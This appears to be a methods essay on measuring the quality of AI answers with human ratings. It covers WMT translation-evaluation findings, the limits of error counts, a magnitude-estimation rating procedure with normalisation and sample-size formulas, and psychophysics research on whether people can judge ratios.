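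*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, in which annotators used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. On passages that all annotators for a language pair had scored, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. The number of errors annotators marked did not predict how well they agreed.

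For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to show annotators competing translations together and to count failures to follow the instructions supplied with a text as errors. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had tested the side-by-side display on English-to-Japanese translations. Annotators needed 54 seconds per passage with three translations on the screen, compared with 78 seconds with one. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. Showing a better translation alongside lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, a far smaller context effect than in the studies of triangles and synthetic voices.

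*In the Blind* (2026) analyses the data that WMT released from its 2026 evaluation, which contain 561,481 marked errors, 49 percent of them major, across 48 systems. Human translation from scratch came first, but the ranks below it depended on the method of averaging. Machine drafts corrected by people came eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document did. Yet these corrected drafts had fewer marked errors than the translations from scratch, 0.81 per passage against 1.22, and a slightly lower total under the MQM weights. The comparison is rough because annotators judged the two on partly different texts, but it suggests that the scores reflect more than the marked errors.

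### Why an error count is a poor meter

Two working light meters agree about a disc. Two groups of annotators can disagree widely about how many errors a translation contains. Popov and colleagues compared three groups on the same English-to-Russian translations from 2024:

| Annotators | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators, using ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
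| The researchers' in-house evaluators, using ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, using a more detailed scheme | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The professional translators worked under different rules, which may explain some of their higher count. But the in-house evaluators used almost the same procedure as WMT's annotators and still marked five times as many errors.

A meter that always reads a fifth of the true value would do no harm here, because the constant *k* in the power law absorbs the factor of five and the exponent stays the same. But the fraction that WMT's annotators missed was not constant. With the MQM weights, the professional translators' total was 9.5 times WMT's for the human translation and 6.7 times for Dubformer. The human translation had the lower total in WMT's data, while Dubformer had the lower total in the professionals' data.

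The groups also disagree about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares rounds of human marking on translations from 2023, using a measure that is 1 when two rounds mark exactly the same text and 0 when their marks don't overlap. The highest value was 0.51. A machine translation researcher who reviewed the 2025 marks for Serbian found non-existent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors.

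Even small changes to the task affect how many errors annotators mark. Zouhar and colleagues' annotators marked 2.8 errors per passage under the older ESA instructions and 3.5 under clearer ones with a better tutorial. In their larger experiment, the count was 1.9 with one translation on the screen and 1.3 with two. The system *Pterodactyl* (2026) entered a 2026 task on separating error-free translations from faulty ones. Its designers could not know in advance whether annotators using the new protocol would draw that line in the same place as before, so they tuned the system's prompts to keep small changes in its cut-off from affecting its results much.

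A designer can avoid much of this by building the items, as Keller did. For example, the designer can insert one, two or four false statements of similar importance into a correct AI answer, so that the number of errors is known before anyone rates it. If accuracy ratings don't fall as errors are added, either the raters are missing the errors or the question isn't measuring the impression it was meant to measure. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones AI systems make.

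Even a careful error count also leaves out what a text does well. In the 2025 evaluation, literary passages got the highest scores, which surprised Kocmi and colleagues. One possible explanation they give is that annotators looking for errors may give high scores to a translation that has none, even if it loses the author's voice or isn't enjoyable to read. The researcher who checked the Serbian marks also re-annotated 40 documents, marking passages that were exceptionally natural and idiomatic. These made up 5.7 percent of the words from GemTrans, a system in the middle of the official ranking, and about 4.2 percent of the words in the human translation. GemTrans also had a fairly high error rate, at 9.6 percent of words, so the error marks alone would have shown only its weakness.

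The gap is wider for AI answers in general. Annotators can mark what is missing from a translation because it has to cover its source text, but an answer to an open question has no such source. A reply of one safe sentence may contain no errors.

The table applies the three questions to five attributes that a developer might want judged.

| Attribute | Does it come in amounts? | Is it one thing? | What could it be checked against? |
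|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Yes, but with a ceiling, so awkwardness may be easier to judge | Mostly, though grammar and simplicity can come apart | Language errors per 100 words, which miss elegance |
| Count of factual errors | Yes, in whole numbers from zero | Only if the errors matter equally; a wrong dose is worse than a wrong date | Fact-checkers can count directly, so raters are needed only for seriousness; the count doesn't measure honesty, since honest writers make mistakes |
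| Completeness | Yes, up to a ceiling | Yes, once someone has listed what the answer must cover | The share of the listed points that the answer covers |
| Tone | No, but friendliness or formality does | No | Nothing for tone as a whole; for formality, perhaps the frequency of slang and contractions |
| Overall quality | Perhaps | No; like helpfulness, it mixes several attributes | Nothing that covers all of it; weighted error counts cover only the faults |

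## Running the session and turning the numbers into scores

Once a developer has chosen an attribute, raters can follow the procedure from *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017), with a few changes to suit AI answers. In that study, Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues collected over 50,000 magnitude estimates from 1,481 workers on a crowdsourcing website, who judged how relevant documents were to a search.

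The documents were news articles that search systems had returned at TREC, a regular evaluation of such systems. The researchers took every document that a system had ranked in its top ten for any of 18 search topics, 4,269 in all. Official assessors had already marked most of these as relevant or not, and six master's students had sorted 805 of them into four levels, from not relevant to highly relevant. The researchers could therefore compare the new numbers with earlier judgements, though those judgements were also human opinions.

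A session had three steps:

1. The worker read an explanation of the method and practised by giving numbers to three lines.
2. The worker read one search topic and answered a multiple-choice question about it.
3. The worker read eight documents on that topic, one at a time, and typed a number and a short reason for each.

At least ten workers judged each document, taking 78 seconds per document on average. They earned $0.20 per batch of eight documents, or about $1.15 an hour, so the total cost of roughly $1,700 is a poor guide to what a study would cost today.

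Suppose a developer wants to know how clearly six versions of an AI system answer questions. A user's question replaces the search topic. The batch contains each version's answer to that question, plus one answer that the developer knows is clear and one known to be confusing.

### Wording the instructions

Maddalena and colleagues let workers use any number above zero, including fractions and decimals. Workers judged each document by its ratio to the one before it, so a document that seemed half as relevant got half the number. The instructions also told workers to first imagine documents of high, medium and low relevance, then a large, a medium and a small number, and to choose numbers whose size felt like a match for each document's relevance. These two rules can conflict. If a worker gives one document 1,000 and the next seems half as relevant, the ratio rule requires 500, which may feel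 far too large for a document of middling relevance. A rating study should keep only the ratio rule, because magnitude estimation depends on it.

In an earlier pilot, *Magnitudes of Relevance*, the same group (Scholer, Maddalena and colleagues, 2014) gave workers nearly the opposite advice, telling them to treat each document individually and not to worry about their previous numbers. Neither study compared the two wordings, but there is an arithmetic reason to prefer a third option, comparing every answer with the same reference item.

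Suppose each comparison adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of *s* on a logarithmic scale. If raters compare each answer with the one before, the ratio between the first and eighth answers depends on seven comparisons, so its error is √7 · *s*, or about 2.6*s*. If they compare every answer with a reference, the ratio between any two answers depends on only two comparisons, so its error is √2 · *s*, or about 1.4*s*. Comparing each answer with the one before is more precise only for neighbouring answers, where the error is *s*.

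The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard for magnitude estimation in food tasting, and much of its advice also applies to text. According to ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), the ratios people hear during training influence them, so a trainer should mention ratios such as 7 to 5 and 5 to 6 as well as 2 to 1. The trainer should also warn people that they will be drawn to round numbers and remind them that any number is allowed.

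For the study of clarity, the instructions could read:

> The reference answer at the top of the screen has a clarity of 100. Give each of the eight answers below a number that shows how clear you find it compared with the reference. If an answer seems three times as clear, write 300. If it seems four-fifths as clear, write 80. You can use any number above zero, and it doesn't have to be round (135 is fine). If you can't make sense of an answer at all, tick "not clear at all" instead of writing a number.

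The tick box is there because the usual scoring method can't handle zeros. Maddalena and colleagues banned zero, and some workers who found a document completely off topic typed an extremely small number instead. For 23 documents, the highest score was at least 10,000 times the lowest, even after the researchers adjusted for each worker's choice of unit. In 15 of these cases, the workers seemed sincere but had used very wide ranges of numbers. With a tick box, the developer can count verdicts of zero separately.

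There is little reason to set an upper limit on the numbers. In the pilot, some workers could use any positive number and others had to stay below 100. The unlimited numbers went as high as 11 million, but their median was 4, compared with 20 for the limited ones. Both groups ranked the documents much as experts had, except that the limited group did worse when marginally relevant and relevant documents alternated. Its typical ranks rose from the first document to the last, while the unlimited group's went up and down as they should. This is weak evidence, because the pilot used only one such sequence.

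### Practising on lines

Lines are good practice material because the exponent for length is about 1, so a rater who understands the task will give a line twice as long about twice the number. Maddalena and colleagues let workers continue if they gave longer lines larger numbers. A worker who gave the numbers 10, 11 and 12 to lines of 2, 4 and 8 centimetres would have passed by getting the order right, without showing an understanding of ratios.

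ISO's training is more demanding. Trainees judge the areas of 18 circles, triangles and squares, from about 2 to 200 square centimetres, and one square appears twice to show how consistently they judge it. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (1999), the previous edition of the standard, adds that trainees should then compare their numbers with the group's average, and that the trainer should explain the method again to anyone whose numbers are very different. ISO expects trainees to master the method after three or four practice tests.

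Few crowd workers would sit through that, but judging about nine lines takes only a few minutes. The developer should keep the line judgements, because they also indicate how widely each rater spreads numbers. Feedback makes them less useful for this, since raters who have seen the group's average may adjust their numbers for lines without changing how they judge answers. The developer could collect the line judgements first, then give feedback only to raters who have misunderstood the task. The instructions should also warn against the stimulus error, which here means guessing a line's length in centimetres.

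### A fixed reference or free numbers

Maddalena and colleagues used no reference item. They cited earlier work in which assigning a number to the first item made people's answers cluster and made some numbers too common. Letting raters choose their own numbers also spares the developer from finding a suitable reference. But each rater then works in a different unit, and the developer must remove these differences afterwards.

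A fixed reference gives raters a common unit. It also lets the developer compare batches that share no other answers, so they can add a seventh version of the system a month later. The reference must still answer the same question as the answers being rated. A compromise is to show everyone the same reference but let each rater choose its number. In WebExp, software for running linguistics experiments online, participants first rate a reference sentence, and the program shows that rating again with later sentences.

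ISO's 1999 edition recommends a reference close to the geometric mean of the items, because an extreme one distorts the differences between items and makes the method less sensitive. For AI answers, this means one of middling clarity, which the developer can find in a small trial. For practice with a fixed reference, ISO suggests assigning it a number from 30 to 100. If the reference were assigned 1, raters would have to use fractions for every worse answer.

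The reference also introduces an error, because a rater who finds it unusually confusing will give all eight answers higher numbers. Dividing by the rater's average removes this error, but also removes the information about how the batch compares with the reference. The developer can keep both sets of scores, using the divided ones to compare answers within a batch and the raw ones to compare batches.

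### One known good answer and one known bad one

Every batch on a topic included the same two documents, one that the students had judged highly relevant and one they had judged not relevant, so every worker saw both ends of the scale. This limits range effects. The two documents also served as a check, because workers couldn't submit a batch if they had given the irrelevant document the higher number.

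Getting these benefits uses a quarter of all the ratings. The check also relies on the earlier judgements being right, and some were not. Maddalena and colleagues examined 34 documents on which the crowd and the students had sharply disagreed. The students were clearly wrong on 14 and the crowd on 9. For the other 11, the description of the topic was too ambiguous to tell who was right.

An AI developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by constructing the pair. If raters are judging clarity, the developer could take a well-organised answer and make a confusing copy by shuffling its sentences and deleting its definitions. The facts stay the same, so a rater who scores the copy higher has probably not read closely. The copy shouldn't be so bad that the six answers under test all look clear beside it.

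If one answer in the pair is plainly better, it is reasonable to reject raters who score the other one higher. But tastes differ on friendliness, so applying the same rule there would delete some of the opinions the study is meant to collect.

### Order and attention checks

Each worker saw the eight documents in a random order. ISO's 1999 edition recommends balanced orders, in which no item benefits from its position or from what comes before it, and random orders only where balance isn't possible. For eight answers, eight orders can be chosen so that each answer appears once in every position and once directly after each of the others. The balance holds only if the number of raters per batch is a multiple of eight.

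The pilot suggests that the order of documents affects their ratings. When documents appeared from least to most relevant, the gap between the top two relevance levels was about half as large as in the reverse order.

Workers also had to pass the question about the topic and spend at least 20 seconds on each document. Those who spent too little time or reversed the known pair were told that their work wasn't accurate enough, but not which response was at fault, and could revise it. About one in ten completed batches had failed at least once. This doesn't include workers who gave up, because the researchers kept no data from unfinished batches. In the pilot, where most of the filtering came afterwards, they removed 51 of 240 workers, 25 for misunderstanding the topic and 26 for writing comments that didn't look like a serious attempt at the task.

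Letting workers revise their numbers is fair to someone who has mistyped one, but a careless worker can keep trying numbers until the batch is accepted, so an AI study should also save the first attempt. The minimum time should depend on the length of the answer, since 20 seconds is plenty for two sentences but far too short for two pages. Written reasons help explain odd numbers, and Maddalena and colleagues used them to tell sincere workers with wide ranges from careless ones. Written reasons are a weaker test of attention now that a worker can have a chatbot write them.

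### What the numbers looked like

The numbers were roughly log-normal (their logarithms followed a bell curve), as is usual in magnitude estimation. On the original scale, most were small and a few were very large. About 99.5 percent of all the numbers fell between 0.001 and 100.

Workers used 1, 2, 5 and 10 especially often. Adjusting for each worker's unit hides these clusters because it multiplies each worker's numbers by a different factor, but it can't restore distinctions that a worker never made.

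Maddalena and colleagues also looked for signs that workers had not been thinking in ratios. One worker gave the first document 54 and the second 76, which would make the second 1.407 times as relevant, an implausibly exact judgement. Only 3,591 of the 7,059 batches passed the researchers' test, which required every number to form a simple ratio, such as 2 or 0.3, with at least one earlier number. The count is hard to interpret because a worker who types 10, 20 and 50 without thinking passes, while one who carefully looks for a number a bit under one and a half times as large fails.

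The order of the scores mostly matched the earlier judgements. Highly relevant documents scored above irrelevant ones 92 percent of the time. Over all pairs of documents at different levels, agreement was lower, at 80 percent, because workers often reversed the order of documents at neighbouring levels. For comparison, the official assessors and the students agreed with each other on 85 percent of pairs.

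Some of this agreement comes from the procedure, which excluded any batch with the known pair in the wrong order. In 2,376 batches, the known pair was the only pair the students had judged, so those batches had to agree with the students perfectly.

The workers agreed less with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.323.

The researchers then used the scores to rank the 129 search systems from TREC and compared that ranking with one based on the official relevant-or-not judgements. They measured the similarity of the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.677 with one common formula for rating systems and 0.222 with another. If there were no ties, 84 percent of the pairs kept their order with the first formula and 61 percent with the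 second.

These changes came mostly from the sizes of the scores. For each document, the researchers had used the three batches whose order agreed best with the official judgements, to reduce the effect of differences in order.

The two formulas treat large scores differently. nDCG adds up the scores of a system's top ten documents, with less credit for lower places, and divides by the best possible total. ERR estimates how soon a searcher would find a satisfying document, and it raises 2 to the power of each score. The effect is mild for categories from 0 to 3, but a document with a magnitude score of 15 counts 32 times as much as one with a score of 10. Much of the reordering in the ERR ranking may therefore come from putting magnitude scores into a formula designed for categories.

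A further test supports this. The researchers kept the students' ratings but relabelled the four levels as 2, 4, 8 and 16, then ranked a set of artificial systems again. Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.870 for nDCG and 0.702 for ERR. When they used the workers' scores instead, tau fell to 0.147 and 0.06, so relabelling explains only part of the change. But the artificial systems were random mixtures of real ones and probably differed so little that almost any change would have reordered them.

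Before looking at the results, a developer should choose the formula that combines the ratings into an overall score for each version. Averaging the logarithms of the ratings is a safe default because it treats a doubling the same way anywhere on the scale.

### Removing each rater's unit

Geometric normalisation divides each of a rater's numbers by the geometric mean of all that rater's numbers for the batch. To see why it works, suppose that rater *i* gives answer *j* the number

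*N*ᵢⱼ = *c*ᵢ · *I*ⱼ^*m*ᵢ,

where *I*ⱼ is the strength of the impression that the answer makes, *c*ᵢ is the rater's unit and *m*ᵢ describes the rater's number use, as in the brightness experiments. Suppose also that all raters have the same impressions. If *G* is the geometric mean of the impressions, the geometric mean of the rater's numbers is *c*ᵢ · *G*^*m*ᵢ. Dividing by it gives

*N*ᵢⱼ / (*c*ᵢ · *G*^*m*ᵢ) = (*I*ⱼ / *G*)^*m*ᵢ.

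The unit *c*ᵢ is gone, but *m*ᵢ remains. In a spreadsheet, one can take logarithms, subtract each rater's average and convert back. Maddalena and colleagues also multiplied the results by the geometric mean of all the numbers for the topic, which returns the scores to a familiar size without changing the ratios within the topic.

Suppose two raters judge four answers. Rater A gives them 5, 10, 20 and 40, with a geometric mean of 14.14. Rater B gives them 1, 4, 16 and 64, with a geometric mean of 8.

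| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A's numbers | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater A, divided by 14.14 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Rater B's numbers | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Rater B, divided by 8 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Rater B, divided by 8, then square root | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

After the division, both raters' scores centre on 1, but A's highest score is still 8 times A's lowest, and B's highest is still 64 times B's lowest. Dividing all of a rater's scores by the same number doesn't change the ratios between them, so this difference in spread needs a separate correction.

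One weakness of the method is that it gives every batch the same average score. If a rater gives four clear answers 20, 20, 40 and 40 and four confusing ones 5, 5, 10 and 10, both batches get scores of 0.71, 0.71, 1.41 and 1.41. The known pair reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It is safer to put one answer from every version into each batch, as in the study of clarity, so that no version gains from being in a weak batch.

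Second, one tiny number can distort a whole batch. If a rater gives seven answers 10 and the eighth 0.001, the geometric mean is 3.16, and dividing by it gives each of the seven ordinary answers a score of 3.16 instead of about 1. Dividing by the median would avoid this.

Maddalena and colleagues tried the median and two midpoints on the logarithmic scale, one between each worker's highest and lowest numbers and one between the numbers for the known pair. The geometric mean of the whole batch agreed best with the earlier judgements. But they measured only whether pairs came out in the right order, so the comparison doesn't show which method best preserves the sizes of the ratios.

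The last step is to combine the raters' scores for each answer. The median and the geometric mean both did better than the ordinary average. If five raters' normalised scores for an answer are 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 50, the median is 1, the geometric mean is 2.2 and the ordinary average is 10.9.

### Correcting the spread with line lengths

The practice lines can help explain why B's numbers are more spread out than A's. Suppose B called lines of 2, 4 and 8 centimetres 10, 40 and 160. The lengths cover a factor of 4 and the numbers a factor of 16, so on logarithmic axes the slope is

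log 16 / log 4 = 2.

If lines look as long as they are, B's impressions of them also covered a factor of 4, and the slope of 2 is B's *m*. Raising B's normalised scores to the power 1/*m*, here the square root, reverses the effect of *m*. If A's slope was 1, A's scores need no correction, and the table's last row matches them exactly.

This assumes that perceived length grows in proportion to actual length for each rater, and that raters use numbers in the same way for AI answers as for lines. If B gave ordinary numbers to lines but still spread the answers over a factor of 64, the correction would rightly leave the difference in place, because B may find the answers more unequal than A does. A common alternative divides the logarithms of each rater's scores by their standard deviation, which gives every rater the same spread and would erase such real disagreement.

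The spread can affect a study's outcome. Maddalena and colleagues split the batches into wide ones, where the known relevant document received a number at least five times that of the irrelevant one, and narrow ones, where the ratio was smaller. They then ranked the artificial systems by nDCG separately for each group. Kendall's tau with the ranking from the students' categories was 0.382 for the wide batches and 0.036 for the narrow ones.

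The second assumption is doubtful, because people's slopes are not very stable even for lines. In *Consistency of individual exponents in cross-modal matching*, Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian (1983) had students give numbers to nine lines between 0.5 and 29.7 centimetres long, and repeat the task after a delay. The average slope was 0.98, close to perfect proportion, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.15 between students.

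| Delay between sessions | Correlation between a student's two slopes |
|---|---|
| A few minutes | 0.36 |
| About an hour | 0.55 |
| One day | 0.35 |
| One week | 0.09 |

A line test from last week is therefore nearly useless, and the developer needs to repeat it in every session. Even when the tests were only minutes apart, a student's first slope only weakly predicted the second (correlation 0.36). If someone's first slope is 1.3, the best guess for the second is about 1.1, so correcting for 1.3 would usually overcorrect. Estimation error doesn't explain the low correlations, because the errors in the slopes were only about a third as large as the differences between students.

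Slopes for loudness were more stable and still correlated after a week. But when Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian changed the starting number between sessions, the correlation was no longer significant, even without a delay. They concluded that people had partly been remembering their earlier numbers, and that lasting personal traits explain only a small part of the differences in slope.

These results also show that the slope of 2 in the example is extreme. A slope of 1.2 would be more typical of a rater who spreads numbers widely, and correcting for that slope would reduce a 64-fold spread to a 32-fold one.

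Three practice lines are too few for this correction. If raters make errors of the same size, lines of 2, 4 and 8 centimetres give a slope about four times less precise than nine lines spaced in equal ratios from 0.5 to 30 centimetres. The error in the slope would be nearly 0.2, which is more than the typical difference between people, so the correction would mostly add noise. Even with nine lines, it's better to use the correction only as a check. The developer can calculate the scores with and without it. If the order of the six versions changes, the developer can't conclude from the study which version is clearer.

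### How many raters each answer needs

A single crowd worker is an unreliable judge. In the pilot, as few as half the workers put two documents from neighbouring levels in the order that experts had, no better than a coin toss, yet the median ranks over all workers were mostly right. The standard formula for the number of raters is

*n* = 1.96² · σ² / *E*²,

where σ is the standard deviation of raters' scores for one item and *E* is the largest acceptable error in their average. The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence.

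Maddalena and colleagues took σ = 2 as typical of their normalised scores and concluded that an error of 2 either way would need about seven workers. But the formula gives 3.84, which rounds up to four. The figures in their table of sample sizes, which they label as 95 percent, match 99 percent confidence, where 2.58 replaces 1.96:

| σ | *E* | Raters for 95 percent confidence | Raters in the published table |
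|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 35 | 60 |

The mistake is on the safe side, since anyone who follows the table will recruit more raters than necessary.

A bigger problem is that a fixed error of 2 means different things at different points on the scale. Most documents in the study scored between about 2 and 15. An error of 2 is tolerable for a score of 15, but it makes a score of 3 almost meaningless. Since the numbers are roughly log-normal, it makes more sense to set the acceptable error as a factor:

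*n* = (1.96 · log *g* / log *F*)²,

where *F* is the acceptable factor and *g* is the geometric standard deviation, the factor by which raters' scores typically differ from their geometric mean. If *g* is 2, getting within a factor of 1.5 takes 12 raters, and getting within a factor of 1.25 takes 38. The developer can estimate *g* from a small trial.

As a rule of thumb, ISO's 1999 edition recommends that a tasting panel have at least 5 highly trained assessors, 20 newly trained ones or 50 ordinary consumers. The consumer panel is the largest because its members must represent the public. A developer who wants to know how clear the answers are to ordinary users needs a similar range of people, whatever panel size the formula gives.

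These numbers are for estimating the score of one answer. To estimate the difference between two answers with the same precision, using separate groups of raters, each group must be twice as large. An estimate of a whole version's quality also depends on which questions the developer chose, and adding raters for the same answers doesn't reduce the uncertainty from that choice. If the developer can collect 400 ratings for a version, 100 questions with four raters each will usually give a better estimate than 10 questions with 40 raters each.

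## Testing whether the numbers behave as ratios

A rater who gives one answer a 10 and the next a 20 may not find the second twice as good. The rater may have only thought "clearly better" and picked a convenient higher number. Telling raters to judge ratios doesn't guarantee that they will, because they may be unable to. Stevens assumed that people could, and in 1996 the measurement theorist Louis Narens made this assumption testable by working out what it implies about people's behaviour.

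### Two conditions on "twice" and "three times"

Narens (2006), in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture*, states the theory for ratio production, where observers adjust a light instead of giving numbers. It has two testable conditions:

- **Commutativity:** making a light twice as bright, and then making the result three times as bright, must end at the same luminance as tripling first and doubling second.
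- **Multiplicativity:** both routes must also end where the single instruction "six times as bright" ends.

Here are three invented observers who all start from 1 candela per square metre. The table gives the luminance they set.

| | Twice | Three times | Twice, then three times | Three times, then twice | Six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 27 | 216 | 216 | 216 |
| Ben | 5 | 12 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
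| Clara | 5 | 12 | 40 | 96 | 70 |

Anna meets both conditions. Her settings are what Stevens's law predicts for an exponent of one third.

Ben's responses satisfy only commutativity. He always multiplies the luminance by 5 for "twice" and by 12 for "three times", wherever he starts. Each phrase therefore stands for a fixed ratio, but the ratios can't all be the ones he was asked for, because doubling and then tripling takes him well past his "six times". Narens proved that in such a case, given some technical conditions, a ratio scale of brightness exists, but the researcher can't take its ratios directly from the number words.

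Clara meets neither condition. Her "three times" multiplies the luminance by 12 when she starts from 1 but only by 8 when she starts from 5, so no ratio scale fits her settings. Anyone who meets multiplicativity also meets the other condition, because if both routes end where "six times" ends, they end at the same place.

Even Anna's result leaves *m*, the exponent for number use, undetermined. If an observer's numbers are the square of the impression, *m* is 2. Told to make a light twice as bright, this observer makes it √2 times as bright, and "three times" and "six times" produce √3 and √6. Since √2 × √3 = √6, the observer passes both tests. The tests can show that people's numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but they can't detect an exponent that stays constant.

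### Tests with tones and lights

Narens suspected from the start that multiplicativity was too strict to hold in practice, and cites several experiments that support this. In the earliest experiment on loudness (Ellermeier and Faulhammer, 2000), ten listeners, including the two researchers, adjusted a tone until it sounded two, three, five, six or seven times as loud as a standard. In other trials they tripled the loudness of a tone they had doubled earlier, or doubled one they had tripled. They made each adjustment 15 times, from two starting levels, usually 40 and 55 decibels.

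Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests, one for each usable combination of listener and starting level. Multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. For most listeners, doubling and tripling in succession ended about 5 decibels above "six times", and on average it ended above "seven times". The 5-decibel gap is roughly five just noticeable differences, so small errors in setting the level don't explain it. Peißner (1999) ran a parallel experiment with the brightness of circles on a screen. Commutativity held for 8 of 11 people, and multiplicativity failed for 9 of the 10 tested for it.

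A 2021 experiment applied the test across sight and hearing. Twenty people saw a grey square while they heard a burst of noise, and followed instructions such as making the sound three times as intense as the light. They then adjusted a second light relative to that sound. A single "six times" adjustment would have ended with a sound instead of a light, so the researchers compared doubling and tripling with an equal match followed by "six times". Each person made 14 adjustments of each kind, 168 in all, and did the experiment twice, once starting from sound and once from light.

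Commutativity failed in 7 of the 40 tests, when about 4 failures would be expected by chance at the significance level used. Multiplicativity failed in 17. This is better than in the experiment with tones, but 14 of the 20 people still violated multiplicativity in at least one of their two tests. A Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for a condition as well as against it, gave weaker support for commutativity than the failure count does. It favoured commutativity by more than three to one in only 8 of the 40 tests, and most of the rest were inconclusive.

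The errors in the two studies also went in opposite directions. "Six times" fell short of doubling and tripling in the experiment with tones, but exceeded it for about three quarters of the people in the 2021 study. A single correction for how people understand "six" therefore can't fix both errors.

### Adding instead of multiplying

An observer can pass the commutativity test without judging ratios, because addition also commutes. Suppose an observer responds to "twice" by adding 1 unit of brightness and to "three times" by adding 2. Either order adds 3 units, so the observer passes. If "six times" adds 5 units, multiplicativity fails, in the direction seen in 2021. But if the added amounts are proportional to the logarithm of the number, the observer passes the multiplicativity test too, because log 2 + log 3 = log 6.

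This ambiguity is older than Stevens's method. In 1872 the Belgian physicist Plateau published a study in which eight artists each painted a grey disc midway between a black one and a white one. Their greys were almost identical, although the artists had worked under different lighting. Plateau took "midway" to mean equal ratios and derived a power law, 80 years before Stevens. If it means equal differences, the result is Fechner's logarithm. Plateau admitted in a footnote that he chose ratios because they seemed more rational.

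Researchers can ask people to judge ratios and differences separately. If two tones have loudnesses of 2 and 8, the tone between them that makes the differences equal has a loudness of 5, and the one that makes the ratios equal has a loudness of 4. In an experiment by Garner (1954) that Narens describes, 13 of 18 listeners chose the same tone for both. In 1961 the psychologist Warren Torgerson suggested that this happens because people perceive only one relation between two stimuli and report it as a ratio or a difference depending on the question.

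Narens showed that if people judge ratios and differences on a common ratio scale, the two kinds of adjustment must also commute with each other. Tripling a tone's loudness and then adding a fixed step must give the same loudness as adding the step and then tripling. Ordinary multiplication and addition don't commute in this way, since 3 × 2 + 1 is 7 but 3 × (2 + 1) is 9. Ellermeier, Narens and Dielmann (2003) tested six people, and the order made no difference for four of them. Narens counts this as evidence for a common scale. It gives less support to reporting that one answer is twice as good as another, because if people don't distinguish "three times as loud" from "louder by this much", their judgments give no reason to prefer the first description.

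### One comparison or two

Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, argued that the one relation is a difference. On this view, people asked for a ratio subtract one impression from the other and then convert the result into a number that sounds like a ratio. Two other psychologists, Rule and Curtis, thought that people might be able to do both, and that the distortion came from how they perceive numbers. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two impressions, the theories give these formulas for the number *N* in a ratio judgement:

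- Birnbaum: *N* = e^(*b*(*s*₂ − *s*₁)), where *b* is a constant
- Two operations: *N* = (*s*₂ / *s*₁)^*m*

The second formula is Birnbaum's extension of a model that Rule and Curtis had fitted to other kinds of judgement. In ten of their experiments, *m* was between 1.1 and 2.1 and averaged 1.47. At that average, a person who calls one weight seven times as heavy as another would feel a ratio of only 3.76.

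Under Birnbaum's formula, each equal step in a rater's impression multiplies the number by the same factor. Birnbaum traced this to the examples in the instructions. If the instructions give 12.5 for "one eighth", 25 for "one fourth" and so on up to 800 for "eight times", people can treat the examples as seven evenly spaced categories. A rater who doubles the number would then mean "one category better".

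Two results support this account. When people compared the darkness of the same grey papers, their largest average "ratio" was 531 if the examples stopped at 400 and 735 if the examples went up to 800. In another experiment, people judged the "ratio" of how easterly two American cities are. That ratio is meaningless because a map has no point of zero easterliness, yet the numbers fitted a ratio model well.

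A study that compares every answer with the same reference item can't decide between the theories, because ratios and differences then put the answers in the same order. The theories make different predictions when both items in a pair vary. For example, the ratio of 4 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 7 to 3, but the difference is smaller. People who use both operations should therefore rank these two pairs in opposite orders when asked about ratios and about differences.

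Birnbaum looked for such reversals in nine experiments, on heaviness, loudness, pitch (two ranges), the darkness of greys and of dot patterns, the easterliness and westerliness of cities, and the likeableness of adjectives from "cruel" to "sincere". In each experiment, the two sets of judgements came out in nearly the same order. The one-operation model also fitted the numbers better in all nine when *m* was 1.47. When *m* was 3, well outside Rule and Curtis's range, it still fitted better in all but the likeableness experiment, which is the closest of the nine to judging a text.

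Rule and Curtis replied that such experiments might miss a second operation, and used simulated data to show how. Their own evidence was that the exponent for judgements of single items roughly matched the one they predicted from judgements of differences. But they didn't vary both items of a pair independently, so their data can't be checked for reversals. The rank orders support Birnbaum's view, at least for attributes like these.

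People can judge some kinds of ratios. Birnbaum accepted that they seem to do so when they compare two differences, such as the distances from San Francisco to Denver and to Philadelphia, which have an obvious zero. *Tests of the abilities to judge ratios of extensive and intensive sensory magnitudes* (Masin, Brancaccio and Tomassetti, 2019) found that people judged ratios of length accurately but ratios of heaviness and brightness inaccurately. A rater who does well on the practice lines may therefore still be unable to judge ratios of clarity.

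Magnitude estimation may add its own distortion. In *Further evidence of the invalidity of the magnitude estimation method*, Masin, Weiss and Brancaccio (2021) had people judge the brightness of a grey disc inside a larger square. The researchers varied the luminance of both, in 12 combinations, because a darker surround makes a disc look brighter. One group marked its judgements on a graphic scale, another stated ratios directly, and a third used magnitude estimation. When the judgements were plotted against one luminance, with a separate curve for each level of the other, the curves were roughly parallel for the first two groups but spread apart for the magnitude estimation group.

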